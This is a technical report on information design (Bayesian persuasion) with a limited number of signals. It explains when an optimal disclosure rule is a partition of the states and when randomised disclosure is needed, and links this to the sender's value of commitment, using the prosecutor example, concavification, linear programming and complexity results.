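# Optimal information design with a finite number of signals: when the best policy is a partition of the state space

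## The sender, the receiver and the limited set of signals

Information design, also called Bayesian persuasion, is a branch of economic theory about how one party, the sender, can influence the decision of another, the receiver, by choosing what information the receiver gets. The sender chooses a disclosure rule, which links the truth to what the receiver sees, and the receiver acts after seeing the result. The sender cannot pay the receiver or lie, so this rule is the sender's only means of influence. For example, a school that decides how test results turn into letter grades is a sender, and the employers who read the grades are the receiver.

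Suppose the school has only five grades. It could sort students into five groups by their results and give each group its own grade. Or it could assign grades partly at random, so that of two students with the same results, one gets a B and the other a C. Sorting is easier to explain and to check, and it is how people usually think of grading. Whether it is also the best policy for the school, as the sender, depends on what the possible states of the world look like.

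### The model

The state ω is the uncertain fact, such as a student's ability or a borrower's credit risk, and Ω is the set of values it could take. The sender and receiver start with the same probabilities over Ω, called the prior. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) lists the order of events. The sender picks a disclosure rule, and the receiver observes the rule. Chance draws the state, and the rule turns it into a signal, possibly with some randomness. The receiver sees the signal and takes an action a. The sender's payoff is W(a,ω), which may depend on the action, the state or both.

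After seeing the signal, the receiver applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each state by the probability of the observed signal in that state, then rescaling so that the results add up to 1. These new probabilities are the posterior. The average of the posteriors, weighted by the probability of each signal, must equal the prior, so a rule that sometimes makes the receiver more optimistic must make the receiver less optimistic at other times. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed that Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction, provided the sender has enough signals.

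The strong assumption is that the sender commits to the rule in advance. Suppose the state ω is a number between 0 and 1, the sender always wants a higher action, and the sender has promised to report whether ω is above or below one half. If ω is 0.3, the sender would much rather report "above". A receiver who knows that the sender is free to do this will ignore the report. Communication in which messages are costless and nothing binds the sender is called cheap talk. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend commitment with cases where it roughly holds, such as a school with a fixed grading policy or a clinical trial that must be registered before anyone is enrolled. They also show that the sender's gain under commitment is an upper bound on the gain from any other form of communication, so the model has some use even where commitment fails.

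The mathematics of persuasion goes back to reports on arms control negotiations that Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns wrote for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1965 and 1968, later collected in Aumann's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. In their basic model, two players play the same game repeatedly, but only one of them knows which game it is, and any move by the informed player can reveal information about it. Their "splitting lemma" shows that the informed player can lead the opponent to any collection of posteriors that averages to the prior, just as the sender can in persuasion.

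*Optimal Information Disclosure* (Rayo and Segal, 2010) puts the idea in a commercial setting. The sender draws a "prospect" that varies in profitability to the sender and relevance to the receiver, and the receiver accepts it if it seems relevant enough. The sender typically does best by giving the same signal to relevant but unprofitable prospects ("baits") and profitable but less relevant ones ("switches"). Kamenica and Gentzkow published the general model a year later.

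### Why only K signals

In the basic theory, the sender can use as many signals as needed without penalty. This is a mild assumption when the number of states or actions is finite because, as Kamenica notes, the sender never needs more signals than the smaller of the two numbers.

Actual disclosure often uses a limited number of signals. Malamud, Cieslak and Schrimpf (2021), in *Optimal Transport of Information*, mention the buckets of credit rating agencies and the ratings of restaurants and hotels. Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, discuss bank lending, where a loan officer must summarize an investigation of a borrower in one internal grade. The officer can decide how thoroughly to investigate but cannot create a new grade. A 1998 survey that they cite found that the fifty largest US banks used from two grades to the low twenties, with a median of five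 passing grades.

*Coarse Information Design* (Lyu, Suen and Zhang, 2023) lists memory, poor channels, crude measuring instruments and convenience as reasons why the number of signals may be limited. One of its examples is the 0-to-10 pain scale that doctors use, since patients could hardly report pain as an exact real number.

The sender may use K signals. If the state is continuous and K is finite, some states must share a signal even when the sender would be happy to reveal everything. With unlimited signals, a sender pools states only when it benefits from doing so. Lyu and colleagues start from this difference. Their sender has a limited number of signals and must decide which parts of Ω to distinguish more finely.

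### Partitions and randomised disclosure

A disclosure rule with K signals is a list of functions π_1(ω), ..., π_K(ω), where π_k(ω) is the probability that the sender sends signal k when the state is ω. Each value lies between 0 and 1, and at every ω the K values add up to 1. The notation comes from Malamud and colleagues. (Their text describes π_k(ω) as the probability of the state given the signal, but their formulas only work if it is the probability of the signal given the state.)

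A partition is a rule in which every π_k(ω) equals 0 or 1, except on a set of states with probability zero. Each state then leads to a single signal. The states that share signal k form a cell, and the receiver learns only which cell the state belongs to. A cell need not be an interval, or even be in one piece.

If the sender instead mixes between signals on a set of states with positive probability, the rule involves randomised disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure of Information to a Privately Informed Receiver* (2021) gives the textbook contrast to a partition, a signal equal to the state plus normally distributed noise. Disclosure can also be random without an explicit randomising device. Kamenica points out that if attendance is unrelated to ability, a school that lets attendance affect grades is randomising from the point of view of an employer who cares only about ability.

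The simplest example has a state uniform on [0,1] and two signals. If the sender uses signal 1 when the state is below a cutoff c and signal 2 when it is above, the posterior means are c/2 and (1+c)/2. With c = 1/2, the means are 0.25 and 0.75, and each signal has probability 1/2. *No Extra Signals Needed* (Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni, 2026) uses the same uniform state with a general number of signals, K.

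If the sender instead sends the wrong signal one time in five, a receiver who sees signal 1 gives probability 0.8 to the lower half and 0.2 to the upper half, so the posterior mean is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35. After signal 2 it is 0.65. This noise moves both means towards 0.5. If the sender sent the wrong signal half the time, both means would be 0.5 and the signals would carry no information.

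Whether noise hurts the sender depends on W. Suppose the receiver's action a equals the posterior mean and W = a². The sender's average payoff is (0.25² + 0.75²)/2 = 0.3125 under the clean cut, 0.2725 under the noisy rule, and 0.25 if the sender reveals nothing. Full disclosure would give 1/3 but needs infinitely many signals, so having only two costs the sender 1/48. This sender wants the posterior means as far apart as possible, and noise brings them closer together. Lyu and colleagues prove that a partition into intervals is optimal for convex payoffs of this sort. A sender with W = −a² wants the means as close together as possible and does best by revealing nothing. The problem is harder when W is convex in some places and concave in others.

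With the number of signals fixed at K, the sender also cannot always average two rules and keep the average of their payoffs, as it could with unlimited signals. When W = a², for example, a cut at 0.4 and a cut at 0.6 each give a payoff of 0.31. Suppose the sender tosses a fair coin to choose between them. If the receiver learns how the coin fell, the average payoff is still 0.31, but the sender has in effect used four signals. If the receiver sees only "low" or "high", the result is a two-signal rule that randomises between 0.4 and 0.6. Its posterior means are 0.26 and 0.74, and the payoff drops to about 0.308.

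### How the receiver responds

So far the receiver has just matched the posterior mean. In general the receiver has a payoff U(a,ω) and picks the action a(k) that maximises its expected value after signal k. Malamud and colleagues let the action vary continuously and assume that U is strictly concave in a, so the best action is the point where the expected marginal payoff is zero. Write G(a,ω) for the derivative of U with respect to a. The response condition is then

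E[G(a(k),ω) | k] = 0 for every signal k,

where E[· | k] is the average under the posterior after signal k. Their assumptions guarantee exactly one solution for each signal. The sender's problem is to choose π_1, ..., π_K so as to maximise the expected value of W(a(k),ω), knowing that this condition fixes each a(k).

In the leading case, G(a,ω) = g(ω) − a for some function g. The condition then reduces to a(k) = E[g(ω) | k], so the action is the posterior average of g. If g(ω) = ω, the action is the posterior mean, as in the example. If g(ω) equals 1 for states above 0.8 and 0 otherwise, the action is the probability that the state exceeds 0.8. When G has this form and W depends only on a, economists call the problem moment persuasion.

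Some receivers do not fit this form. Suppose the receiver wants a close to ω but minds errors more when ω is high, with U = −(1+ω)(a−ω)²/2. Then G = (1+ω)(ω − a), and the receiver's action is a weighted mean of ω that gives higher states more weight. After signal 1 from the cut at 1/2, this receiver chooses about 0.267, while the first receiver chose 0.25 with the same posterior.

Malamud, Cieslak and Schrimpf write the leading case as G = g(ω) − a, while *Persuasion by Dimension Reduction* (Malamud and Schrimpf, 2022) switches to a − g(ω) for moment persuasion. Both forms give the same action, because multiplying a function by −1 does not change where it equals zero. But the general assumption in both papers is that G falls as a rises, which is true only of the first form, so this report uses G = g(ω) − a from here on.

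The response condition requires an action that can vary smoothly. A judge who can only convict or acquit does not satisfy it, because the choice jumps at some threshold as the evidence changes.

### Three questions about the best rule

An example in *Explainable Information Design* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that three questions are separate: whether some optimal rule is a partition, whether every optimal rule is a partition, and what the cells look like. In the example, the state is uniform on [0,1], there are two signals, and the sender earns 1 if the posterior mean is exactly 1/3 or exactly 2/3, and 0 otherwise.

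One optimal rule is π_1(ω) = 1 − ω and π_2(ω) = ω. It randomises in every state except the two endpoints, and it produces exactly the means 1/3 and 2/3, so the sender always earns 1. The sender can also get these means from a partition, by sending signal 1 when ω lies between 1/12 and 7/12 and signal 2 otherwise. So some optimal rules are partitions, but not all. In this partition, the cell for signal 2 has two separate pieces. A single cut cannot produce both means, because a mean of 1/3 requires a cut at 2/3, which leaves a mean of 5/6 on the other side and a payoff of only 2/3.

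Cells in several pieces also occur in less artificial settings. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a school's students have grade averages spread evenly from 0 to 100. A good company hires students whose expected average is at least 80, and a second company hires those from 40 up to 80. The school earns 1 for each student placed at the good company, 0.9 for each placed at the second and 0 for each left unplaced. If it reveals nothing, every student has an expected average of 50 and goes to the second company, so the school earns 0.9 per student. Its best scheme gives an A to students above 77.5 or below 2.5, who average exactly 80 together, and a B to the rest, who average exactly 40. This partition earns the school 0.925 per student, though no real school would be likely to use it.

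A partition is optimal if the sender can't do better by randomising. In *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, Kamenica and Lin (2024) say that a committed sender values randomisation if the best payoff over all rules is strictly higher than the best payoff over partitions. Even then, the sender might prefer a partition. Chen and colleagues doubt that a sender can credibly commit to a randomised rule in practice. Breaking such a rule is harder to detect than breaking a cutoff. If a school uses a cutoff, one student with a score of 85 and the wrong grade is enough to show that it broke its rule. But it would take many students' grades to show that a school gave a B to 35% of students with that score after promising it to 43%.

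The answers depend on whether the prior is atomless, meaning that every single state has probability zero. The uniform prior on [0,1] is atomless, but a prior over "good" and "bad" is not. A partition assigns each state to one signal, so if "bad" has probability 0.7, all of that 0.7 goes to the same signal. The sender can divide it only by randomising, as the prosecutor does in Kamenica and Gentzkow's best-known example. With an atomless prior, the sender can split any group of states that has positive probability by giving one signal to some of them and another to the rest.

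Kamenica states in a footnote that if Ω is uncountable and the receiver has finitely many actions, the sender loses nothing by sticking to partitions. An uncountable Ω is not enough, since a prior on [0,1] that puts all its weight on two points behaves like a prior over two states. The useful condition is that no single state has positive probability. Malamud and Schrimpf assume slightly more, that the prior has a density. A prior spread evenly along the diagonal of a square, for example, gives every point probability zero but has no density on the square. They also quote Rayo and Segal, who worked with discrete states and used randomisation to keep the problem tractable, but suspected that it would be unnecessary with a continuous distribution of prospects on a convex set. Malamud and Schrimpf proved this under smoothness conditions on the payoffs, and found that the set does not have to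 be convex.

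## Why randomised disclosure can be needed when the state has finitely many values

When there are few states, a partition can leave the sender with only poor choices. In an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow, the sender is a prosecutor and there are two states, since the defendant is either guilty, with probability 0.3, or innocent. A judge earns 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, and so convicts whenever the posterior probability of guilt is at least 1/2. The prosecutor earns 1 for a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and designs the investigation, for example by choosing whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but must by law report its full outcome.

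If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge always acquits. If it reveals everything, the judge convicts 30% of the time. A space of two states has no other partitions, so 30% is the best that a partition can do, as Kamenica and Lin point out. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. This report has probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and exactly half of the defendants who receive it are guilty. The judge is then indifferent and, by the usual convention, breaks the tie in the prosecutor's favour, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that 70% are innocent. (If the judge acquitted in a tie, the prosecutor could include slightly fewer innocent defendants and get as close to 60% as desired.)

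No disclosure rule can raise the conviction rate above 0.6, because at least half of the defendants whom the judge convicts must be guilty and only 0.3 of the probability is on guilt. To reach 0.6, the prosecutor has to send the "guilty" signal for every guilty defendant and for innocent defendants with total probability 0.3, which leaves the judge just willing to convict. A partition cannot do this, because the innocent state has probability 0.7 and a partition must assign all of it to one signal.

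### Concavification

Kamenica and Gentzkow find the best rule with a graph. Let μ be the posterior probability of guilt, and let v(μ) be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver acts on that posterior. For the prosecutor, v is 0 below 1/2 and 1 from 1/2 upwards. A disclosure rule produces posteriors that average to the prior, and its payoff is the average of v over those posteriors. With two signals, the payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the points on the graph of v at the two posteriors.

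The best payoff is therefore V(0.3), where V is the concavification of v, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below v. Here V rises along the line 2μ from (0, 0) to (1/2, 1) and then stays at 1, so V(0.3) = 0.6. The two posteriors are the values of μ at the ends of the line, 0 and 1/2. Their probabilities must be 0.4 and 0.6, because 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The disclosure rule sends each signal in a given state with probability equal to the posterior probability of the state times the overall probability of the signal, divided by the prior probability of the state. An innocent defendant therefore gets the signal "guilty" with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7.

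A partition of two states can only produce the posteriors 0, 1 and the prior itself. The best partition reveals the state, which gives the prosecutor an expected payoff of 0.3, the height at the prior of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Randomising can also produce the posteriors in between. This would not help if v were convex or concave throughout, as with the payoffs a² and −a² earlier, but the prosecutor's v jumps at 1/2 and is neither.

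The judge in effect guesses the state and earns 1 for a right guess. Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026), in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, worked out exactly when randomising strictly helps against such a receiver. Suppose there are two states, 0 and 1, and state 0 is more likely. Let d₀ and d₁ be the sender's gains in states 0 and 1 if the receiver guesses 1 instead of 0. Their conditions then amount to d₀ > 0 and d₀ + d₁ > 0.

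If the sender reveals nothing, the receiver always guesses 0. Full disclosure changes the guess only in state 1, which is worth d₁ to the sender per unit of probability on that state. The mixed rule pools each unit of state 1 with an equal amount of state 0, and the receiver guesses 1 for both, which is worth d₁ + d₀. So mixing beats full disclosure if d₀ > 0 and beats revealing nothing if d₀ + d₁ > 0. Both conditions hold for the prosecutor, for whom d₀ = d₁ = 1.

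With M states, Kazıklı and colleagues show that the sender needs only posteriors that are uniform over some group of states. There are 2^M − 1 of these, or seven when M = 3, so a computer can find the optimum by checking combinations of them. If the best partition reveals every state, the sender gains from randomising if and only if mixing some pair of states helps. They also show that, for this type of receiver, randomising can be needed only if v has a jump, because either full or no disclosure is optimal when v is continuous, whatever the prior.

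### How many states need randomising

Graphs of v are no use with more than three states, but linear programming still works. Suppose the sender has already decided which action each signal should lead to. Dughmi and Xu (2015), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, treat each signal as a recommendation that the receiver must be willing to follow. Write p(ω) for the prior probability of state ω, and x_k(ω) = p(ω)π_k(ω) for the probability that the state is ω and the sender sends signal k. The sender's expected payoff is the sum of x_k(ω)W(a(k),ω) over all states and signals, which is linear in the x's. There are two kinds of constraint:

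- For each state, x_1(ω) + ... + x_K(ω) = p(ω).
- For each signal k and each other action b, the receiver must not prefer b, so the sum over ω of x_k(ω)[U(a(k),ω) − U(b,ω)] must be at least 0.

These constraints are linear too. A linear program over a bounded region has an optimal solution at a corner, where the number of positive variables is at most the number of binding constraints (not counting the requirement that variables be non-negative). Suppose there are n states and m of the receiver's constraints bind. Then at most n + m of the x's are positive. Each state needs at least one positive x, and each state where the sender randomises needs at least two, so some optimal rule randomises in at most m states.

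In the prosecutor's problem, the positive x's are 0.3 for guilty defendants with the signal "guilty", 0.3 for innocent defendants with "guilty", and 0.4 for innocent defendants with "innocent". The only binding constraint on behaviour is that the judge must be willing to convict after the signal "guilty", so m = 1, and the prosecutor randomises in one state, innocence.

The same argument applies to a receiver whose action varies smoothly. With the actions fixed at their optimal values, the response condition gives one linear equation for each of the K signals, so some optimal rule randomises in at most K states, however many states there are.

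Similar counting arguments apply to other problems. *Bayesian Persuasion under Ex Ante and Ex Post Constraints* (2020) cites a result of Doval and Skreta that a sender facing n states and m constraints on averages across signals needs at most n + m signals. If each posterior must instead meet the constraints separately, n signals are still enough. *Extreme Equilibria* (2026) uses a 1988 theorem by Winkler in the same way for correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 combinations of actions but only 20 incentive constraints, so an equilibrium at a corner of the set of correlated equilibria can use only a small share of the combinations.

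When the actions and signals are fixed, m does not grow with n, so the share of states that need randomising goes to zero as the number of states grows. For example, suppose the prosecutor can also use the last digit of the defendant's case number, which has nothing to do with guilt. There are now 20 states, and each innocent one has probability 0.07. If the prosecutor sends "guilty" for all guilty defendants and for innocent ones with four of the ten digits, the policy is a partition and the conviction rate is 0.3 + 0.28 = 58%. To reach the maximum of 60%, the prosecutor must also send "guilty" with probability 2/7 in one more state. With the last two digits there are 200 states, and a partition reaches 59.4%, so randomising, still in only one state, adds just 0.6 percentage points.

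The method is even simpler with two actions. *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (2024) treats the sender's problem as packing a knapsack with items that can be cut. The items are states, and the knapsack is the signal that leads to the sender's preferred action. An item's value is the sender's gain from including it, and its weight is the receiver's loss. States in which the receiver also gains have negative weight, so they go in first and make room for others. The sender then adds the remaining states, starting with the highest value per unit of weight, until the knapsack is full, and cuts at most the last one. In the prosecutor's case, the guilty state makes room for 0.3 and the innocent state weighs 0.7, so 3/7 of the innocent state fits.

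*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) represents the states as segments of a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its state's probability. Some optimal rule reveals only which side of a cutoff the realised point is on. For the prosecutor, guilt runs from 0 to 0.3, innocence from 0.3 to 1, and the cutoff is at 0.6. A cutoff can fall inside at most one state's segment.

The bound of m applies to corner solutions. There may be other optimal rules that randomise in many more states.

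How much the sender randomises also affects welfare. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, call an outcome efficient if no other assignment of actions to states, including those the receiver would refuse to follow, would make one player better off without hurting another. For almost all payoffs, efficiency requires that the number of actions used in each state, summed over states, is less than the number of players plus the number of states. With one sender and one receiver, this allows at most one state in which two actions occur. The prosecutor's rule meets this condition, and Arieli and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Ichihashi that persuasion with two actions is always efficient. But with one safe action and several risky ones, the sender's best rule exceeds the limit for a wide range of priors and receivers, because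 the sender has to randomise more to keep the receiver obedient. The outcome is then generically inefficient.

### Fewer signals than states

The prosecutor needed only two signals and had both, but a sender with too few signals may have to randomise even if a partition would be optimal with more. Aybas and Turkel study this case with finitely many states in the June 2026 version of their paper. They replace concavification with what they call k-concavification, in which the sender still looks for posteriors that average to the prior and give the highest average of v, but may use at most K of them. Once K reaches the smaller of the number of states and the number of actions, the two methods give the same result.

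They also show that the sender can choose affinely independent posteriors, meaning that none is a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights. If the posteriors were dependent, the sender could shift probability among the signals while keeping the average posterior equal to the prior. The payoff changes linearly with such a shift, so the sender can shift in a direction that does not lower the payoff until some signal has zero probability, and then drop that signal.

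With K signals, the posteriors lie in a flat slice through the prior of at most K − 1 dimensions. Aybas and Turkel describe the sender's problem as choosing a slice and then doing ordinary concavification inside it. With three states, the possible posteriors form a triangle. If the sender has two signals, the slice is a line segment through the prior, and its two end points act as the states of a simpler problem.

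In the paper's main example, a receiver chooses between a safe action and one risky action for each state, and takes a risky action only if the posterior probability of the matching state is at least T. The sender earns 1 if the receiver takes any risky action and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are three states with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and T = 0.7. With three signals, the sender can reveal the state and earn 1, so a partition is optimal.

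With two signals, the best partition earns only 1/2. It reveals whether the state is state 1 and leaves the receiver to take the safe action otherwise. Merging state 3 with state 1 gives a posterior of 2/3 on state 1, which is just too low, and merging it with state 2 gives only 1/2 on state 2. But the sender can earn 1 by randomising. In Aybas and Turkel's rule, the sender sends signal 1 in state 1, signal 2 in state 2, and in state 3 sends signal 1 with probability 2/3 and signal 2 otherwise. The posteriors are (0.75, 0, 0.25) and (0, 0.75, 0.25). The probability of state 3 stays at 1/4 after either signal, so the rule fully separates states 1 and 2 but reveals nothing about whether the state is 3. Any probability from 4/7 to 6/7 would work as well as 2/3.

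If T is 0.8, two signals are no longer enough to earn 1. Aybas and Turkel's rule always sends signal 1 in state 1, and sends it a quarter of the time in states 2 and 3. The posterior on state 1 after signal 1 is then exactly 0.8, and the payoff is 5/8, while the best partition still earns 1/2. The rule randomises in two states, although only one constraint binds. The sender can also get 5/8 with a corner solution that randomises in only one state, by sending signal 1 half the time in state 2 and never in state 3.

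#### What one more signal is worth

Let V(K) be the sender's best payoff with K signals, with the lowest possible payoff set to zero. Aybas and Turkel prove that, for K of at least 2, an extra signal adds at most 2/(K − 1) times V(K). The proof starts from the best rule with K + 1 signals and merges the two that contribute least to its payoff, V(K + 1). Those two contribute at most a share 2/(K + 1) of that payoff, and the merged signal can't contribute less than zero, so merging loses at most that share. Therefore V(K) is at least (K − 1)/(K + 1) times V(K + 1), and rearranging gives the bound.

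The bound cannot be improved, as an example with four equally likely states and T = 3/4 shows. With two signals, the sender does best by targeting one state and mixing in enough of the others to bring its posterior down to 3/4, which earns (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. With three signals, the sender can target three states and spread the fourth evenly over their signals. Each posterior is then (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4, and the payoff is 1. The third signal therefore adds 2/3, exactly twice V(2). The best partition earns 1/4 with two signals and 1/2 with three.

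In this family of examples, the last useful signal can be worth more than the ones before it. Aybas and Turkel give a case where V(K) = (K − 1)/8 for K below 8, and V(8) = 1. With seven or fewer signals, one must lead to the safe action, and each extra signal adds 1/8. The eighth adds 1/4, because the sender no longer needs a signal for the safe action.

Applying the bound repeatedly shows that V(K) is at least K(K − 1)/(m(m − 1)) times V(m) for any m > K. For example, the sender's payoff with two signals is at least 1/28 of the payoff with eight.

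### The difficulty of finding the best rule

Dughmi, Kempe and Qiang (2018), in *Persuasion with Limited Communication*, study how much the sender loses when the number of signals is limited, and how hard it is to compute the best rule under that limit. In their main setting, a seller posts a price to a buyer without knowing the buyer's value for the item. The sender is a mediator who knows this value, and the receiver is the seller.

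If the mediator wants to maximise the seller's revenue, the best rule is a partition of buyers into K consecutive ranges of value. A short algorithm finds it, but the loss from limited signals can be severe. Suppose buyers' values are 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2^n, with probabilities proportional to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A fully informed seller earns the same expected amount from each value, say 1, and so n in total. A seller who must set one price for a whole group earns less than 2 from it, because each higher value is half as common as the one below. With K signals the seller therefore earns less than 2K, or less than 2K/n of the full-information revenue. With 100 values and five signals, this is under 10%.

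If the mediator instead wants to maximise total welfare, which here is the value of the item to those who buy it, the best rule may have to split a state. In an example from Dughmi and colleagues with two signals, out of every twelve buyers two have value 1, one has value 2, two have value 3 and seven have value 4. The optimal rule groups one in seven of the value-4 buyers with values 1 and 2, and the rest with value 3. The seller is then willing to charge 1 in the first group and 3 in the second, so every buyer buys and welfare is 38 per twelve buyers. A partition must keep all the value-4 buyers together, and the seller will then charge their group 4. The best partition separates them from everyone else, and the seller charges the others 2, so the value-1 buyers do not buy and welfare is 36.

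Once the seller's prices are fixed, the best rule solves a linear program. The hard part is choosing which K prices to aim for. For persuasion problems in general, Dughmi and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find a rule that gets within any constant factor of the best payoff with K signals. So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even 1% of the optimum in every case.

Requiring a partition can make the best disclosure rule harder to compute. Miltersen and Sheffet (2012), in *Send Mixed Signals*, study an auctioneer who knows what kind of item is for sale and sends one public signal to the bidders. Earlier work had shown that finding the best partition is strongly NP-hard. Miltersen and Sheffet show that a linear program finds the best randomised rule efficiently, and that in some cases this rule earns twice as much as the best partition.

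The hardness result is about the worst case, and *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) identifies two kinds of problem where more is possible. Suppose the receiver chooses one of n actions, such as products to buy. In the symmetric case, shuffling the payoffs among the actions does not change their probability, as when products appear in random order. Gradwohl and colleagues compute the optimal rule with K signals efficiently for many such problems. They also show that K signals always secure at least K/n of the payoff from n signals, and that no higher guarantee is possible. With two signals instead of eight, the guarantee is a quarter, compared with 1/28 from Aybas and Turkel's general bound.

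In the second case, the actions' payoffs are independent but can have different distributions. If every signal must give the receiver at least what the best action would give without any information, an efficient algorithm guarantees 37.5% of the best payoff when K = 2, and a more elaborate one approaches 63% as K grows.

The solution to the symmetric case also shows in which states the sender randomises. For each state, Gradwohl and colleagues plot every action as a point, with the receiver's payoff on one axis and the sender's on the other. The optimal rule uses the points where a line of a certain slope, the same in every state, touches the outer boundary of this set. The sender mixes two actions only in states where the line runs along the edge between them, because elsewhere it touches at a single action.

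## How often a partition is optimal with finitely many states, and what that says about commitment

With finitely many states, the sender sometimes needs to randomise. Kamenica and Lin work out how often this happens. They also find that, apart from coincidences in the payoffs, a partition is optimal exactly when the sender could do just as well without commitment.

Kamenica and Lin's model has finitely many states and actions, and more signals than either, so the limit K does not bind. A payoff table lists U and W for every action in every state. With |A| actions and |Ω| states, it has 2|A||Ω| entries, which they scale to lie between 0 and 1. A property is generic if the set of tables that lack it has zero volume (Lebesgue measure), so a table with entries drawn uniformly at random has the property with probability 1. For example, having no two equal entries is generic.

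Without commitment, the sender and receiver play a cheap-talk game. In equilibrium, the sender chooses its best signal in every state, given how the receiver responds, and the receiver takes the best action given what the signals reveal. Kamenica and Lin call commitment valuable if the sender's best payoff with commitment is strictly higher than in its best cheap-talk equilibrium. Commitment is valuable to the prosecutor, who without it would call every defendant guilty and never get a conviction.

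Their first theorem is that, generically, commitment is valuable if and only if a committed sender values randomisation. Commitment can still be valuable if randomising is banned. For example, a prosecutor who could use only partitions would get the guilty convicted if he could commit, but would get nobody convicted if he could not.

### Why an optimal partition needs no commitment

Suppose a partition is optimal. For any group of states, the receiver is indifferent between two actions only if the payoff table satisfies a certain linear equation, and the set of such tables has zero volume. There are finitely many groups of states and pairs of actions, so generically the receiver has a single best action in every cell of the partition. Since there are finitely many actions, that action stays best if the posterior changes slightly.

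Suppose that in some state ω the partition leads to action a, but the sender would prefer action b, which the partition induces elsewhere. A committed sender could send b's signal in state ω with a small probability ε. The receiver would still respond to every signal as before, and the sender would gain ε times the prior probability of ω times W(b,ω) − W(a,ω), so the partition would not be optimal. Under an optimal partition, therefore, the sender never wishes it had sent a different one of the signals, and it would follow the same rule without commitment.

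The prosecutor's best partition, which reveals the state, fails this test. The prosecutor would like innocent defendants convicted too, and the judge would still convict if the prosecutor reported "guilty" for a few of them. The lie that would tempt the prosecutor under cheap talk therefore suggests a better rule under commitment.

This half of the proof uses only signals the partition already uses, so it also works for a sender with K signals, if the comparison is with cheap talk that uses the same K. *The (No) Value of Commitment* (2025) gives a similar condition for general principal-agent problems: commitment has no value if, after any small change to the optimal mechanism, the agent could still respond in one of the ways that gave the principal its best payoff.

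The other half starts from a cheap-talk equilibrium that gives the sender its full commitment payoff, and shows that some partition also gives the sender that payoff. First, the receiver cannot mix between two actions after a signal. If it did, both players would have to be indifferent between the actions at the same posterior. Generically, the sender and receiver are indifferent at different sets of posteriors. The sender could then split the signal into two, moving the posterior in opposite directions while keeping the receiver indifferent, and have the receiver take the sender's preferred action after each. This would raise the sender's payoff above the maximum, which is impossible.

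Second, the sender generically ranks any two actions strictly in every state, so all the signals it sends in a given state must lead to the same action. Merging the signals that lead to the same action produces a partition. This half of the proof needs an extra signal because the first step splits one, so it does not carry over to a sender with only K signals.

### What happens when payoffs coincide

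Kamenica and Lin give an example for each direction in which the theorem can fail. Both have two equally likely states. In the first, the sender earns 1 from action b and 0 from action a. The receiver strictly prefers a in state 1 and is indifferent in state 2. The sender's best rule reveals the state and earns 1/2, while cheap talk earns 0. Commitment therefore helps the sender even though randomisation does not.

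This happens because the receiver is indifferent in one of the cells. Suppose the receiver gains 0.02 from choosing b in state 2 and loses 1 from choosing b in state 1. The sender can then also send the signal for b 2% of the time in state 1, which raises its payoff from 0.5 to 0.51. The theorem holds again, but randomisation adds only 0.01 to the sender's payoff, compared with 0.51 from commitment.

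In the second example, there are three actions, and the payoffs are as follows.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender, state 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Sender, state 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Receiver, state 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Receiver, state 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The sender's best rule earns 1 by inducing posteriors on state 2 of 1/3 and 1, which requires randomising in state 2. The only partitions, full disclosure and no disclosure, each earn 1/2. Cheap talk also earns 1. After the signal that leaves the posterior at 1/3, the receiver tosses a coin between actions 1 and 2, which makes the sender in state 2 indifferent between the two signals. This works only because both players are indifferent between actions 1 and 2 at the same posterior. If the payoffs change slightly, commitment becomes slightly valuable, while randomisation is still worth about 1/2. So a small value of commitment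 does not imply a small value of randomisation.

Their second theorem shows that if a sender must randomise in its best cheap-talk equilibrium, it would generically gain from commitment. The converse is false, since the prosecutor gains a great deal from commitment but gets no convictions under cheap talk, with or without randomising.

### The share of payoff tables

By Kamenica and Lin's third theorem, commitment has no value for at least a share 1/|A|^|A| of payoff tables, where |A| is the number of actions. This holds for any number of states and any prior that gives every state positive probability, and the share converges to 1/|A|^|A| as the number of states grows. By the first theorem, a partition is optimal for the same share of payoff tables. With many states, the share is about 1/4 for two actions, 1/27 for three, and 1/256 for four.

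The lower bound comes from a rule in which the sender tells the receiver which action the sender likes best in the current state. If the receiver is always willing to follow, the sender gets its favourite action in every state and has no use for commitment. Group the states by the sender's favourite action. When the payoffs are random, the receiver's best action for a given group matches the sender's with probability 1/|A|. The groups do not overlap, so the probabilities multiply, and with at most |A| groups the product is at least 1/|A|^|A|.

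The share converges to this bound because, with many states, every action is almost certainly both players' favourite in some state. With two actions and 20 states, the chance that this fails is below 1%. An optimal rule must then use every action, since otherwise the sender could gain by occasionally revealing a state in which both players favour the missing one. If every action is available under cheap talk, the sender will pick its favourite in each state. So commitment has no value only if the receiver accepts the simple rule.

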